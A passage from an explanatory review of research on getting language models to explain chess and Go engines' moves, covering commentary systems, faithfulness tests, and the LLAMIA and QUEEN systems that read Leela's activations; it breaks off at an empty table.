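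*Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine* (Zang, Yu and Wan, 2019) added commentary on plans and the state of the game. Its commentary system includes a neural chess engine that turns the board into activations, then uses them to predict moves and each side's chances. The text generator reads the same activations. To write about a plan, the system lets the engine play on against itself for several moves and passes the resulting moves and positions to the generator, which learns which ones to comment on.

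This setup resembles a decoder, since a text generator reads a game network's activations. But training rewarded the generator for reproducing forum members' comments on forum members' moves. A decoder meant to report on an existing agent also has to leave that agent unchanged, whereas here training adjusted the engine together with the generator, so the engine's activations came to help write comments as well as choose moves.

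Chess-playing raters gave the best version 3.91 out of 5 for accuracy and 3.51 for insight, close to the 3.88 and 3.58 they gave the original human comments. Fixed templates scored higher on accuracy (4.03) but much lower on insight (3.02), presumably because a template that only names the move is hard to get wrong. Zang and colleagues point out that the same move can have different motivations in different contexts. Their system can pick up such differences when the boards differ, but it can't distinguish between two players who make the same move on the same board for different reasons.

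In *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines*, Lee, Wu and colleagues (2022) kept the chess engine Leela separate from the language model and passed its analysis to the model as short text tags. One tag grades the move, from excellent to blunder, by how far it lowers the chance of winning compared with Leela's best move. Another names that best move. During training, the tags came from the human comments, so the language model learned to write comments that fit their tags. Leela then supplied the tags for new positions, so the comments could reflect Leela's evaluation even though much weaker players had written the training text.

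Crowdworkers who had first solved checkmate puzzles preferred these comments to those of the 2018 system in at least 72% of comparisons. The study also included a rival model that produced chess comments without receiving the board or the move. For descriptions of moves, the crowdworkers preferred Lee and colleagues' system to this model in only 55 of 100 comparisons, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The figure was 65 for comments on move quality and 67 for comments comparing moves. Even people who can find a checkmate are therefore not very reliable judges of whether a comment has anything to do with the game, at least when it only describes a move. The forum data also contained comments about plans, but the researchers did not evaluate the system on these and warned that it would probably get them wrong without further tags.

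Of these commentary systems, the one in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (Kim, Goh and colleagues, 2024) draws most directly on the internals of an existing agent. The researchers used an older version of Stockfish to score 200,000 positions for concepts such as king safety, mobility and passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop). For each concept, they trained a linear probe to separate the top 5% of positions from the bottom 5%, using activations from the last layer before Leela's policy and value heads. The probes were right 91% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected from guessing, although positions from the two extremes should be easier to separate than ordinary ones.

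To explain a move, they scored each concept before and after the move and ranked the concepts by how much their scores had changed. They then gave the language model GPT-4o the top-ranked concepts in words, the engine's evaluation and a list of the attacks on the board. For a queen move to d3, the top concepts were pawns, Black's passed pawns and the safety of White's king, and GPT-4o wrote that the move supports the advance of the passed pawn on c3.

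Five players rated above 1500 on Chess.com judged comments on 50 moves. On a scale from 0 to 1 for correctness, GPT-4o scored 0.36 alone, 0.43 with the engine's evaluation, and 0.60 with both the evaluation and the concepts. With both, its comments were about as correct as the human ones (0.62), and the judges found them more relevant and complete. Correctness improved mainly because GPT-4o made fewer simple errors. References to illegal moves or missing pieces fell from 46% of comments to 20%, while wrong evaluations of the move or position stayed at about a third.

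The concept scores come from Leela's activations, but their ranking measures what a move changed, which may not be why it was chosen. If a player pushes a passed pawn, the score for passed pawns may well rise whether the player wanted a new queen or just to get the pawn out of danger. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether changing the concept vectors inside Leela would make it choose another move, and the moves they explained were again those of forum members. They acknowledge that Stockfish's own concept scores would be more accurate. They prefer Leela's because its activations may contain knowledge that humans lack, and because the extracted concepts could help find the cause when the engine goes wrong. The second reason holds only if Leela uses those concepts when it chooses a move. Either way, GPT-4o receives only a few words, and other researchers have since compared passing on an agent's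 knowledge as text with passing on its activations.

### Can a player follow the explanation?

The commentary studies relied on people's opinions of the text. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) used a stricter test, which was whether a description of a strategy helps someone play it. They define a strategy as a rule that assigns a move to every position, so an engine's strategy is the moves it would choose. They call a description faithful if a player can recover those moves from it. A description that is faithful in this sense need not describe the computation that led the engine to its moves.

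A complete strategy is far too large to describe, so the descriptions cover chess puzzles a few moves long. Stockfish finds the best move from the starting position for the player solving the puzzle, then the opponent's three best replies, then the best answer to each, and so on to the end of the puzzle. The result is a small tree of moves. A language model (OpenAI's o3 or the smaller gpt-oss-120b) receives the tree as structured data and describes it in English. In some versions, it also receives keywords for the puzzle's themes, such as "fork", or revises its text for up to three rounds in response to criticism from a second copy of itself.

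A description that covers only the expected line may fail as soon as the opponent does something else. The test therefore looks for the opponent's most damaging replies:

1. The player, who may be a person or a language model, reads the description and makes a move.
2. Stockfish selects three strong replies for the opponent, and the player answers each of them.
3. Stockfish evaluates the three resulting positions, and play continues from the one that is worst for the player.
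4. The last two steps repeat until the puzzle ends, and the final position gives the score.

The score converts Stockfish's evaluation into an estimated chance of winning:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 · cp))

Here cp is the player's advantage in hundredths of a pawn, so an advantage of three pawns gives a score of 0.75. The table shows averages over 100 puzzles for two language models acting as players. Some rows include a description, which o3 wrote.

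| What the player receives besides the board | o3 as player | gpt-oss-120b as player |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Theme keywords | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| Description written from the keywords | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| The engine's tree as structured data | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Description written from the tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The same description after revision | 0.851 | 0.654 |
| Stockfish playing by itself | 0.877 | 0.877 |

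English descriptions of the tree provided most of the benefit of the tree itself. The keywords didn't help o3, because a player who knows that a puzzle contains a fork still doesn't know which piece to move. They helped gpt-oss-120b more, especially once o3 had turned them into a description, but Cui and colleagues attribute part of this gain to moves that o3 added from its own knowledge of chess. Adding moves can also hurt the player's performance. When gpt-oss-120b wrote descriptions from the keywords, o3's score fell to 0.519, lower than with no description. In one puzzle, both models wrote descriptions recommending queen captures when the only legal capture was with the king.

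Revision helped o3 but not gpt-oss-120b, whose descriptions of the tree became longer and less accurate. As the player, o3 scored 0.795 with gpt-oss-120b's original descriptions and 0.678 with the revised ones. In one case, the revised description still recommended the right first move but concluded that Black was lost, although the original had concluded that Black would come out ahead.

Thirty university students then played 30 puzzles from a children's book on chess tactics. Each student solved a third of them without help, a third with the book's own solutions and a third with o3's descriptions. Their average score was 0.437 without help, 0.531 with the book and 0.513 with o3. Perfect play would have scored 0.722. When the test followed only the opponent's best reply, students scored higher with o3 (0.604) than with the book (0.573). Cui and colleagues suggest that o3's descriptions convey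 the main line well but the side variations less well. The differences between the two kinds of description are small compared with the standard deviations of about 0.12 to 0.13, so the evidence that both helped is stronger than the evidence that either was better.

The test has two weaknesses. First, a player can follow a good move without believing the reason given for it. In one puzzle, o3's description told White to take a pawn on d5 with the queen, but the piece on d5 was a knight. The capture was still the winning move, so a player who made it would score well despite the false reason. Second, the score also depends on the player's own skill. In Xiangqi (Chinese chess), o3 scored only 0.453 when given the engine's tree, although perfect play would have scored 0.651. The researchers infer that o3 may treat the tree as a hint and rely partly on its own, much weaker, understanding of Xiangqi.

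The tree also does not show how the engine finds its moves. The researchers build it by asking Stockfish for its choice in one position after another. If Leela's policy network made the same choices throughout the tree, it would receive the same description, even though it chooses each move in a single pass, while Stockfish searches. That description would be equally useful to a student.

### When an outside explanation is enough

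For teaching, a language model's explanation may be all anyone needs. A student who asks why the knight sacrifice wins wants to know about the checkmate that follows, and learning how Leela found the move wouldn't help the student find the next one. Cui and colleagues found that average scores rose with o3's descriptions among weaker, middling and stronger players alike, so explanations of this kind can improve people's play without referring to an agent's activations.

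Outside explanations also have practical advantages. An engine can check many claims about a position, which makes them much easier to verify than claims about what an agent was computing. The method works with any engine that outputs moves, without new training. When a strong agent plays the only winning move, the reason the move is good probably overlaps considerably with the reason the agent chose it.

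The case for asking a language model is weakest when the agent makes a mistake. The language model can explain what is wrong with a losing move, but not why the agent preferred it. Someone who wants to correct the agent, or predict its next mistake, needs to know the cause. The case is also weak for strong moves that no human understands, because the language model has no good human explanation to draw on and may invent one.

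### Language models asked about their own moves

An agent that can write English may still explain its moves poorly. In 2026, researchers trained two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to answer chess puzzles with the first move of the solution and no written reasoning, then asked them to explain their moves. The models got better at the puzzles, but their explanations did not improve. Llama's explanations were partly unreadable and referred to pieces only by their squares, while gpt-oss-20b gradually lost the ability to write clearly about chess.

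That loss makes the chess result hard to interpret, since a model that can no longer discuss chess can't explain its moves even if it has some access to its own reasoning. A second game gives clearer evidence. The researchers invented it for the experiment, so the models could not have learned its rules in earlier training. Each side has one piece on a 4-by-4 board and can capture only when moving from squares that form a checkerboard pattern. Both models learned to choose good moves, but they typically made up incorrect rules when asked about their play. In another version, the models wrote out their reasoning before each move, and training rewarded good moves. They still couldn't state the rules afterwards, and gpt-oss-20b still said it didn't know them.

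The models did better at explaining a task where they had learned to sort numbers in increasing order, but that rule is easy to guess. When the researchers trained models on another task, which involved adding two numbers, the models often named the correct rule, but they had named it about as often before the training. Even a correct explanation may therefore come from general knowledge rather than access to the computation.

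These results show that a network can choose good moves and write English without having learned to describe how it chooses the moves. Both models are small and narrowly trained, so larger models with broader training may do better. The results also aren't direct evidence against decoders, which researchers train specifically to turn activations into words.

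## What happens when a language model is connected to a chess or Go network?

In the autumn of 2026, two research groups published preprints about language models that read a chess network's activations. S I and colleagues designed LLAMIA to use a chess network's knowledge to predict human moves, judge puzzles and comment on games. Bhaskar and colleagues designed QUEEN to play well and explain its own moves. These systems come closer than earlier ones to a decoder for an existing game-playing agent, but neither group set out to build a decoder, and neither trained or tested its system to report what the chess network computed.

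There is no direct comparison between the two. Bhaskar and colleagues wanted to make one, but LLAMIA's models were not publicly available when they wrote their paper. This also meant that outsiders couldn't check LLAMIA's results.

### How LLAMIA reads Leela

LLAMIA, by S I and colleagues, connects Leela's BT4 network to the 4, 8 and 14 billion parameter versions of Qwen3, an open language model. Qwen3 can use tools to make a move on the board, take it back, or request Leela's assessment of a position. It receives the assessment both as a short text listing the top moves with their probabilities and values, and as a series of 32 vectors computed from Leela's activations.

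The bridge that produces these vectors is a small three-layer network. It takes in 1,024 numbers from layer 14 of BT4's 15 layers and turns them into 32 vectors, each as long as Qwen3's token vectors. But BT4 has 1,024 numbers for each square, and the paper doesn't explain how it combines the 64 lists into one. If the researchers averaged them, for example, the bridge would lose much of the information about where on the board each feature belongs. That would matter for questions about look-ahead, since Jenner and colleagues found traces of Leela's later moves by examining individual squares.

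The researchers chose layer 14 because the bridge made the smallest errors there when trained to predict Leela's move. The exact choice among the late layers probably matters little. The researchers' probes for the best move two half-moves ahead were 37% accurate at layer 5, 92% at layer 12 and 89% at layer 14. However, choosing a layer by how well it predicts the final move favours layers where the network's choice of move is almost fixed. A decoder that reads only layer 14 can't report moves that Leela preferred in earlier layers and then dropped, unless layer 14 still contains traces of them.

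LLAMIA's average score on the researchers' tests rose from 45.1 with 4 vectors to 54.9 with 16 and 56.9 with 32, then was 56.7 with 64. The vectors all come from the same 1,024 numbers, so adding more can't add information about the position. It may just make that information easier for Qwen3 to use.

### LLAMIA's two training stages

In the first stage, Leela and Qwen3 stay fixed and only the bridge learns. The researchers took 5 million positions from Lichess, ran each through BT4 once without search, and recorded the activations and the move that the policy head rated highest. Training then minimises this loss:

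L = −E [ log p(m | z, q) ]

Here m is Leela's move, z is the 32 vectors, q is a question such as "top move?", and p is the probability that Qwen3 gives to the move. E means the average over all positions. If Qwen3 gives Leela's move a probability of 50%, the loss for that position is 0.69, and at 5% it is 3.0. Since Qwen3 can't change at this stage, the loss falls only if the bridge produces vectors that make Qwen3 more likely to name Leela's move.

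In the position with the knight sacrifice, the right answer is knight to g6. The loss therefore rewards the bridge for passing on Leela's chosen move, which anyone can read from the policy head, but does not directly reward it for passing on the rook's later move to h4. The paper's appendix describes questions that also cover the evaluation, the principal variation, the legal moves and a brief description of the position. A principal variation would include the rook move, whether or not Leela represented it.

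In the second stage, Qwen3 and the bridge learn together by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training makes its more successful attempts more likely. The method, called DAPO, has Qwen3 make eight attempts at each task and compares them with each other:

A = (R − μ) / σ

R is the reward for one attempt, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Training raises the probability of the text in attempts with a positive A and lowers it for the others, with a limit on how much a single update can change. These adjustments apply only to the text that Qwen3 wrote, including its moves and its calls to Leela. The bridge is also trained, because the training signal passes back through Qwen3 to the 32 vectors.

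The reward depends on the task. When LLAMIA predicts a person's move, the reward is 1 if the move that person played comes first in its ranking, 0.5 if it comes second and 0.25 if it comes third. Training collapsed when only first place was rewarded. For puzzles, the reward grows as LLAMIA's estimates get closer to the ratings and votes of Lichess users. For comments, GPT-4o determines the reward by comparing LLAMIA's text with a human reference.

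None of these rewards depends on whether a statement about Leela's computation is true. When LLAMIA predicts how someone rated 1100 will play, the right answer is often a move Leela would not play. Training therefore teaches LLAMIA to use Leela's activations as evidence about people, and it could do this well but still describe Leela poorly.

### Six tasks and the "verbalization debt"

S I and colleagues tested LLAMIA on six tasks:

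- Ordinary human moves: predict the move of a Lichess player with a given rating, between 1100 and 1900.
- Unusual human moves: do the same for top grandmasters, for players short of time, and for games between players of very different strength.
- Puzzle difficulty: rank puzzles by how hard people find them.
- Puzzle interest: rank puzzles by how much Lichess users like them.
- Move explanation: say what a player was trying to do with a move, or why it was better than the alternatives.
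- Game commentary: narrate a whole game. For this task, the researchers matched 1,900 games to transcripts from the YouTube channel Agadmator.

LLAMIA-Verb was built to measure how much a language model loses when a chess network's knowledge reaches it only as text. It has the same language model, chess network, training data and rewards as the bridged system, but no bridge. Instead, it receives Leela's top moves, evaluations and principal variations in about 150 tokens of text. The gap between the two systems is called the verbalization debt.

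The table compares the 14-billion-parameter versions with GPT-5.1, which also received Leela's output as text but had no special training. Rank correlation is 1 when the system puts puzzles in the same order as people, and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. BLEU-2 measures how many words and word pairs the system's text shares with a human comment. The last two columns both show results for LLAMIA because the paper's summary table and detailed tables disagree.

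| Task | Measure | GPT-5.1 with text | LLAMIA-Verb | LLAMIA, summary | LLAMIA, details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human moves | % predicted | 45 | 45 | 53 | 53 |
| Unusual human moves | % predicted | 40 | 39 | 49 | 57 |
| Puzzle difficulty | rank correlation | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Puzzle interest | rank correlation | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Move explanation | BLEU-2 | 37.5 | 33.2 | 45.8 | 50.3 |
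| Game commentary | GPT-4o score, 0 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

LLAMIA did better than LLAMIA-Verb on every task, whichever column one uses. The gap is smallest for ordinary human moves, presumably because people often play one of Leela's top moves, which the text lists. It is largest for puzzle interest. A larger language model doesn't close the gap, since the smallest LLAMIA scored 0.38 on puzzle interest and the largest LLAMIA-Verb scored 0.08. The gap also grew during reinforcement learning, and by the end LLAMIA's combined reward was two to three times LLAMIA-Verb's.

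The two systems also used Leela differently. GPT-4o classified the strategy used in 500 attempts by each system on each task. LLAMIA-Verb followed Leela's top recommendation in 62% to 76% of attempts on every task. When predicting human play, LLAMIA consulted Leela and then chose a different move in 48% of attempts. When commenting on games, its most common strategy, used in 40% of attempts, was to try out a move, request a new assessment and compare the two positions. Neither the prompt nor the rewards specified this strategy.

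S I and colleagues conclude that text is a structural bottleneck. The results show more clearly that LLAMIA-Verb made little use of the particular text it received. GPT-5.1 scored at least as well as LLAMIA-Verb on every task, and much better on commentary, without training on them. GPT-5.1 is probably a far more capable model, but its scores suggest that Leela's output in words contains more usable information than LLAMIA-Verb learned to extract.

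The researchers attribute the result for puzzle interest to the full set of move probabilities and values, which a summary of the top moves leaves out, but a longer text could list those numbers. It is also unclear how many of them LLAMIA-Verb received, because the paper's description of the assessment tool mentions a probability and a value for each move, and by default the tool examines every legal move once. A fairer test of the bottleneck would give the text-only system a complete list, perhaps with concept scores like those that Kim and colleagues passed to GPT-4o. Some of Leela's knowledge may well be hard to put into words, but this comparison doesn't show how much.

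GPT-4o scored the commentary in the test, and its scores were also the reward in training. This makes the comparison with GPT-5.1 less fair, because GPT-5.1 wasn't trained on that reward. It doesn't favour LLAMIA over LLAMIA-Verb, since both were trained on it.

### Discrepancies in the LLAMIA paper

Three of LLAMIA's six scores differ between the summary and the detailed tables, not always in the same direction. Its score for unusual human moves is 49 in one place and 57 in another, where the caption above also gives 49. The tables on the choice of chess network and the number of vectors list 56 for predicting human moves, which matches neither figure. The puzzle table has the placeholder "XX.X" for the share of puzzles GPT-5.1 solved, but according to the text, that cell contains a dash because the figure would be meaningless.

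Some of the paper's claims also conflict with its data. It states that LLAMIA achieves the highest score on all six tasks, but LLAMIA scores 53 on ordinary human moves, while Allie, a program trained on 93 million games to predict human moves, scores 55. It also claims that LLAMIA plays like a person without any training on human moves. According to the appendix, the second stage of training included 500,000 positions paired with the moves people played, and rewarded LLAMIA for predicting them.

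According to one part of the appendix, Qwen3 receives new vectors after every change to the board. According to another, it receives them when it requests an assessment. This is the most important discrepancy for a decoder, because anyone tracing a statement back to Leela's activations would have to know which position those activations came from.

The gap on puzzle interest is too large for errors of this size to explain, and both sets of tables give the same figure for it. Smaller differences, such as the gap between LLAMIA and the specialist programs for human moves, deserve little weight until the researchers correct the tables or release the models.

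### What chess players thought of LLAMIA

The researchers also recruited 14 club players rated at least 1700 and kept the 12 who were best at distinguishing human play from computer play. In the first study, each watched ten clips of ten half-moves and guessed which player was the computer. They correctly identified LLAMIA 39% of the time and LLAMIA-Verb 72% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They said LLAMIA-Verb's moves felt too consistent and that it never played a dubious one. This fits a system that usually follows Leela's recommendation.

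In the second study, the same players compared comments by the two systems on 15 positions. They preferred LLAMIA's in 72.2% of 180 judgements and had no preference in 10%. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave LLAMIA 4.30 for accuracy and LLAMIA-Verb 3.20. For insight, which means revealing something about the position that isn't obvious, the scores were 4.20 and 2.50. S I and colleagues take the larger gap in insight as a sign that the vectors preserve Leela's reasons for its moves but text doesn't. However, the players could judge only whether the comments were plausible, not whether they were faithful.

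Another part of the study relied less on opinion. The players read a comment and estimated which side was ahead, and the researchers correlated their estimates with Stockfish's evaluation. In simple positions, the correlation was 0.82 with LLAMIA's comments and 0.79 with LLAMIA-Verb's. In complex positions, it was 0.69 with LLAMIA's comments, 0.28 with LLAMIA-Verb's and 0.15 with no comment. This is good evidence that LLAMIA's comments convey useful information about who is winning, although it rests on 12 people and a few positions at each level of difficulty. But Leela's value head already outputs an evaluation, so a reader could learn who is winning without a decoder.

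The researchers also looked at which of the 32 vectors Qwen3 attended to in one position with a mating threat. When Qwen3 was prompted for the move of a player rated 2000, its attention concentrated on features related to the mate. For a player rated 1100, its attention spread to the pieces that could be captured. Leela's activations were identical in both cases. One position is weak evidence, but it illustrates that the information LLAMIA takes from Leela depends on the task. A good answer about a weak player's move might therefore leave out what was most important in Leela's evaluation.

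### A bridge to KataGo

S I and colleagues also built a small version for Go, which reads a KataGo network's activations just before the network splits into its policy, value and ownership heads. There, KataGo has 384 numbers for each of the 361 points on the board, and the bridge handles each point separately. Training followed the same two stages, but the second used only 8,000 positions.

This version only predicts the moves of amateur players at two levels, 5 kyu (intermediate) and 5 dan (strong). With the largest language model, it predicted 48% of moves at the lower level and 50% at the higher. The text-only version predicted 36% and 39%, and the language model without KataGo predicted 13% and 19%. A KataGo network trained specifically to imitate people reached 46% and 50%. So the bridge can also carry useful information from a Go network, even with little training data. But the researchers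 didn't ask the system which stones were in danger or who would own a corner, so nobody knows yet whether a language model could describe KataGo's activations in words.

Other recent work on Go and language doesn't use such a bridge. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tests a version of LoGos, a language model that recommends Go moves and writes its own analyses. LoGos didn't reliably change its use of Go terms when the researchers changed the stones that the terms referred to. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) trains a small transformer from scratch on Go commentary, so that its activations encode KataGo's estimate of the winning chances. KataGo supplies the correct answers, but the transformer never receives KataGo's activations. The closest forerunner of a decoder for Go may be a 2022 study by Tomlin and colleagues, who used the activations of Go policy networks to predict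 which terms human commentators would mention. Their method predicts only a chosen set of terms, so it resembles a probe more than a system that answers questions.

### How QUEEN reads Leela

QUEEN combines BT5, a newer Leela network that also has 15 layers and 1,024 numbers per square, with SmolLM3, a language model with about 3 billion parameters. To bridge the two, Bhaskar and colleagues inserted 16 new blocks between the language model's layers, rather than turning Leela's activations into tokens. Each block reads one set of Leela's activations, starting with the earliest and moving to later layers.

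The blocks use cross-attention, a form of attention in which one network reads from another. As SmolLM3 processes each token, the block compares the language model's activations with Leela's activations at all 64 squares. Squares that match well receive a large weight. The block then adds a weighted mixture of information from the squares to what SmolLM3 has computed. In simplified form:

d′ = d + tanh(α) · Σ wₛ vₛ

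Here d is the language model's activation vector, vₛ is a vector computed from Leela's activations at square s, and wₛ is that square's weight. The weights add up to 1. The number α controls the strength of the connection. It starts at zero, which makes tanh(α) zero, so at first SmolLM3 works exactly as it did before. Training then strengthens the connection gradually, which avoids feeding the language model a lot of meaningless numbers.

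If someone asks which pieces attack g6, the block can give a large weight to g6 or to the squares of the attacking pieces, and the weights can change with every word of the answer. The researchers first trained the bridge on questions that a program can answer from the rules of chess. They kept Leela and SmolLM3 fixed, apart from new tokens for squares and pieces. After this training, the system could answer questions about a position but couldn't yet write an explanation.

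### Seven rounds of search and rewriting

The first training explanations came from another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which analysed 15,000 positions at a cost of $652. The researchers kept the 8,602 analyses whose recommended move was legal and not a mistake. They counted a move as a mistake if, according to Stockfish, it lowered the expected chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. After training on these examples, the system wrote fluent explanations but still recommended many poor or illegal moves.

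To improve it, Bhaskar and colleagues adapted an idea from AlphaZero. A player who examines the positions after each candidate move usually judges the current position better than one who doesn't, so a network can improve by learning to reproduce the results of its own search. In numbers, the rule is a form of the Bellman update:

V(p) = max over moves m of −V(p after m)

V(p) is the value of position p for the player about to move. After a move it is the opponent's turn, so the sign changes. The researchers applied the same rule to explanations in English. Each round had five steps:

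1. The model explains each of about 400,000 positions and names three promising moves. If Stockfish considers all three poor, its own best move replaces the worst of them.
2. The model explains the three positions that these moves lead to.
3. If one of the new explanations recommends a mistake, the process starts again from that position. This finds positions that are too hard for the model but whose follow-ups it understands.
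4. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three explanations into one explanation of the starting position. It must choose the move that leaves the opponent worst off, and its instructions forbid it to add any chess analysis of its own.
5. A program compares the main line of the merged explanation with that of the model's first attempt. If the new line is worse at the point where they differ, it discards the explanation. The rest become training data, between 150,000 and 285,000 examples per round.

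Training in these rounds updates both the bridge and the language model, with the language model's learning rate at a tenth of the bridge's. The training settings don't include a learning rate for Leela, so it presumably stays fixed.

The researchers estimated QUEEN's playing strength on the Lichess scale from 32 games against eight chess programs. Its rating was 1782 before the first round and then 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697. The median grandmaster on Lichess has a blitz rating of 2730. With so few games, a rating could easily be wrong by 100 points, so the drop from 2539 to 2434 may be chance, but the total gain of 915 points is clearly too large for that.

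Stockfish played a large part in this improvement. The researchers used it to identify mistakes, supply missing good moves and filter the explanations. They also replaced the number in each merged evaluation with Stockfish's. When QUEEN writes that White is ahead by half a pawn, that figure reflects its training on Stockfish's evaluations and may differ from the output of Leela's value head.

### How good are QUEEN's explanations?

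A QUEEN explanation contains a recommended move, a principal variation and several paragraphs of prose. Bhaskar and colleagues checked the moves with Stockfish on 1,000 tactical puzzles and 1,000 positions from ordinary games. To assess the prose, they had GPT-5.6 Sol score each explanation from 1 to 5 on structure (the choice of moves and variations), concepts (the use of ideas such as forks and pins) and fluency (the quality of the English). The table also includes C1-4B, a language model of similar size trained specifically on chess. It lost all 32 of its games and doesn't produce a full line.

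| Model | Rating | Puzzle lines without a mistake | Ordinary lines without a mistake | Structure | Concepts | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 68.8% | 66.6% | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 66.9% | 63.0% | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 65.1% | 61.5% | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 35.6% | 47.1% | 2.82 | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| C1-4B | lost all games | – | – | 2.48 | 2.16 | 4.94 |

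QUEEN is best at recommending a first move. In ordinary positions, 97.1% of its first moves were free of mistakes, compared with 89.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its advantage mostly disappears over the whole line, and a two-point difference on 1,000 puzzles could be chance. About a third of its lines contain a mistake. Longer lines also do worse on this measure because each additional move is another chance to go wrong.

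The weakest score, 2.76 for concepts, is well below those of the two stronger general-purpose models. The judge was instructed to give a 3 to an explanation that is generally correct but has serious errors about patterns in the position, and a 2 to one made up mostly of such errors. In a sample explanation in the paper, QUEEN describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, although knights start on b8 and g8. Yet after its first training, the system could name the piece on any square almost without error, so it can evidently have access to a fact and still write something false about it.

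The training process probably explains this. Stockfish checks the moves in every new explanation, but nothing checks the words around them. If the model calls a move a fork when it attacks only one piece, Qwen3.8 may copy the claim into the merged explanation, and the next version of the model learns it. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that errors can spread this way. The seven rounds greatly improved the moves but did nothing to ensure that the reasons were true. The paper's conclusion describes QUEEN's prose as comparable in coherence to that of much larger models, but only the structure score supports this.

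These scores also come from a single language model, and the study had no human judges. The model scored its own explanations alongside the others and had written the examples that QUEEN first learned from, so it may give higher scores to explanations that discuss chess the way it does.

Even a perfect score for concepts would only show that QUEEN's statements are true of the position. QUEEN explains its own recommendation, which often differs from Leela's. Bhaskar and colleagues treat this disagreement as a good sign, because they didn't want a system that copies Leela's move and then invents a reason. But an explanation of a different move doesn't help someone who wants to know why Leela chose its move.

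QUEEN's vocabulary also comes from outside Leela. QUEEN learned its style of explanation from examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Another version learned instead from sentences built from Stockfish's older, hand-written evaluation rules. That version described the same kind of activations in different terms and initially reached higher ratings. So the terms QUEEN uses to explain a move reveal little about how Leela represents it.

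### Comparing the interfaces

A decoder can report only the information that its interface passes to the language model. Besides cross-attention, Bhaskar and colleagues tried turning Leela's activations into 64 vectors placed before the text, a design closer to LLAMIA's. The table compares both designs with LLAMIA's bridge and with plain text.

| Interface | What reaches the language model | Size of the bridge | What stays fixed while the bridge first learns |
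|---|---|---|---|
| Text (LLAMIA-Verb) | about 150 tokens of moves and evaluations | no bridge | – |
| 32 vectors (LLAMIA) | 1,024 activations from one layer, converted | not reported | Leela and the language model |
| 64 vectors (tested for QUEEN) | activations from all squares and layers, compressed | 83 million parameters | Leela only |
| Cross-attention (QUEEN) | activations from all squares and layers, looked up as needed | 470 million parameters | Leela and the language model |

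QUEEN's bridge draws on 16 sets of activations with 64 squares each and 1,024 numbers per square, or about a million numbers, which is about a thousand times as many as LLAMIA's bridge receives. But access to more activations doesn't guarantee more accurate answers. On questions about the current position, the 64-vector design was about as accurate as cross-attention. On the hardest questions, which concern legal moves and attacks after a series of moves, it was 93.2% accurate, compared with 96.1% for cross-attention. The 64-vector design also worked well only when the researchers let the language model change slightly during training. A third design, the largest at 612 million parameters, wrote the converted activations directly into the language model's memory of earlier tokens and did worst in early tests.

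The answers to all of these questions follow from the board and the rules, so a narrow interface may be enough. It might not be enough for questions about look-ahead, which may depend on details at individual squares and layers. QUEEN's design at least gives the language model access to these details.

The two systems' computing requirements are hard to compare. LLAMIA adds 32 vectors each time it consults Leela, but it averages 1.9 calls per question, compared with 2.9 for the text-only version, and so takes 1.4 seconds per question instead of 2.2. The paper reports 22.6 GPU-hours of training, which seems too low. On the 32 processors used, that would be about 42 minutes for 3,000 rounds of reinforcement learning, so the figure may refer to hours on the whole cluster. QUEEN's cross-attention takes up no space in the text but adds computation for every token. Its bridge needed up to 240,000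 training steps of 256 questions each before the seven rounds of search began.

Leela stays fixed in both systems, unlike the engine in Zang and colleagues' commentary system. But both groups later trained the language model too, so it could then store chess knowledge in its own parameters and answer from that.

The systems also handle future positions differently. QUEEN receives Leela's activations for the current position only, so it has to work out later positions itself. LLAMIA can make a move on the board and run Leela again. This should help with commentary, but it can produce misleading answers when such a system is used as a decoder. Suppose someone asks LLAMIA whether Leela foresaw the rook's checkmate when it chose the knight sacrifice. LLAMIA could play the knight move and Black's capture, run Leela again, and find that it now strongly prefers the rook move to h4. LLAMIA might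 well then answer yes. But the new activations come from a position where checkmate is only one move away, and Leela would prefer the rook move there even if it had never represented that move in the original position. To answer the question, a decoder would have to use only the activations from the run that produced the knight move.

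## How can game rules and engines supply the correct answers?

Training a decoder can take millions of questions and answers, far more than people could write by hand, but a program can generate them. It can take the answers from the rules of the game, a complete solution of the position, an engine's search, the agent's own outputs, or people's written comments. Answers from the rules, a solution or an engine are true of the position, those from the agent's outputs are true of the agent, and comments record what somebody thought worth mentioning. The source matters because a decoder learns to describe whatever its training answers describe, however the questions are worded.

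### Answers from the rules

The rules are the most reliable source of correct answers, since a short program can apply them to any position without error. Bhaskar and colleagues took positions from Lichess and wrote 13 types of question for QUEEN, each with three wordings. Static questions ask what stands on a square, a file or a diagonal, or how much material each side has. Dynamic questions ask how the pieces can move and interact, for example which captures and checks are available, what attacks or defends a square, and whether a position is checkmate.

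Both kinds also come in a "future" version, which gives a sequence of one to eight moves and asks about the position that results. The paper illustrates the four combinations with a single position:

- Static, current: which pieces are on the g-file? A white pawn on g2, a white bishop on g5, a black pawn on g7 and the black king on g8.
- Dynamic, current: which pieces can give check? The white bishop on d3, by moving to h7.
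- Static, future: after the other bishop moves to h4, which pieces are on the fourth rank? A white pawn on d4 and the bishop on h4.
- Dynamic, future: after White's pawn moves from e3 to e4, what attacks or defends d5? A knight on c3 and the pawn on e4 attack it, and Black's queen, knight and c-pawn defend it.

The bridge learned these sets one after another. Each new stage also repeated some earlier questions, so that the system wouldn't forget how to answer them.

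| Stage | New questions | Repeated questions | Maximum training steps | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
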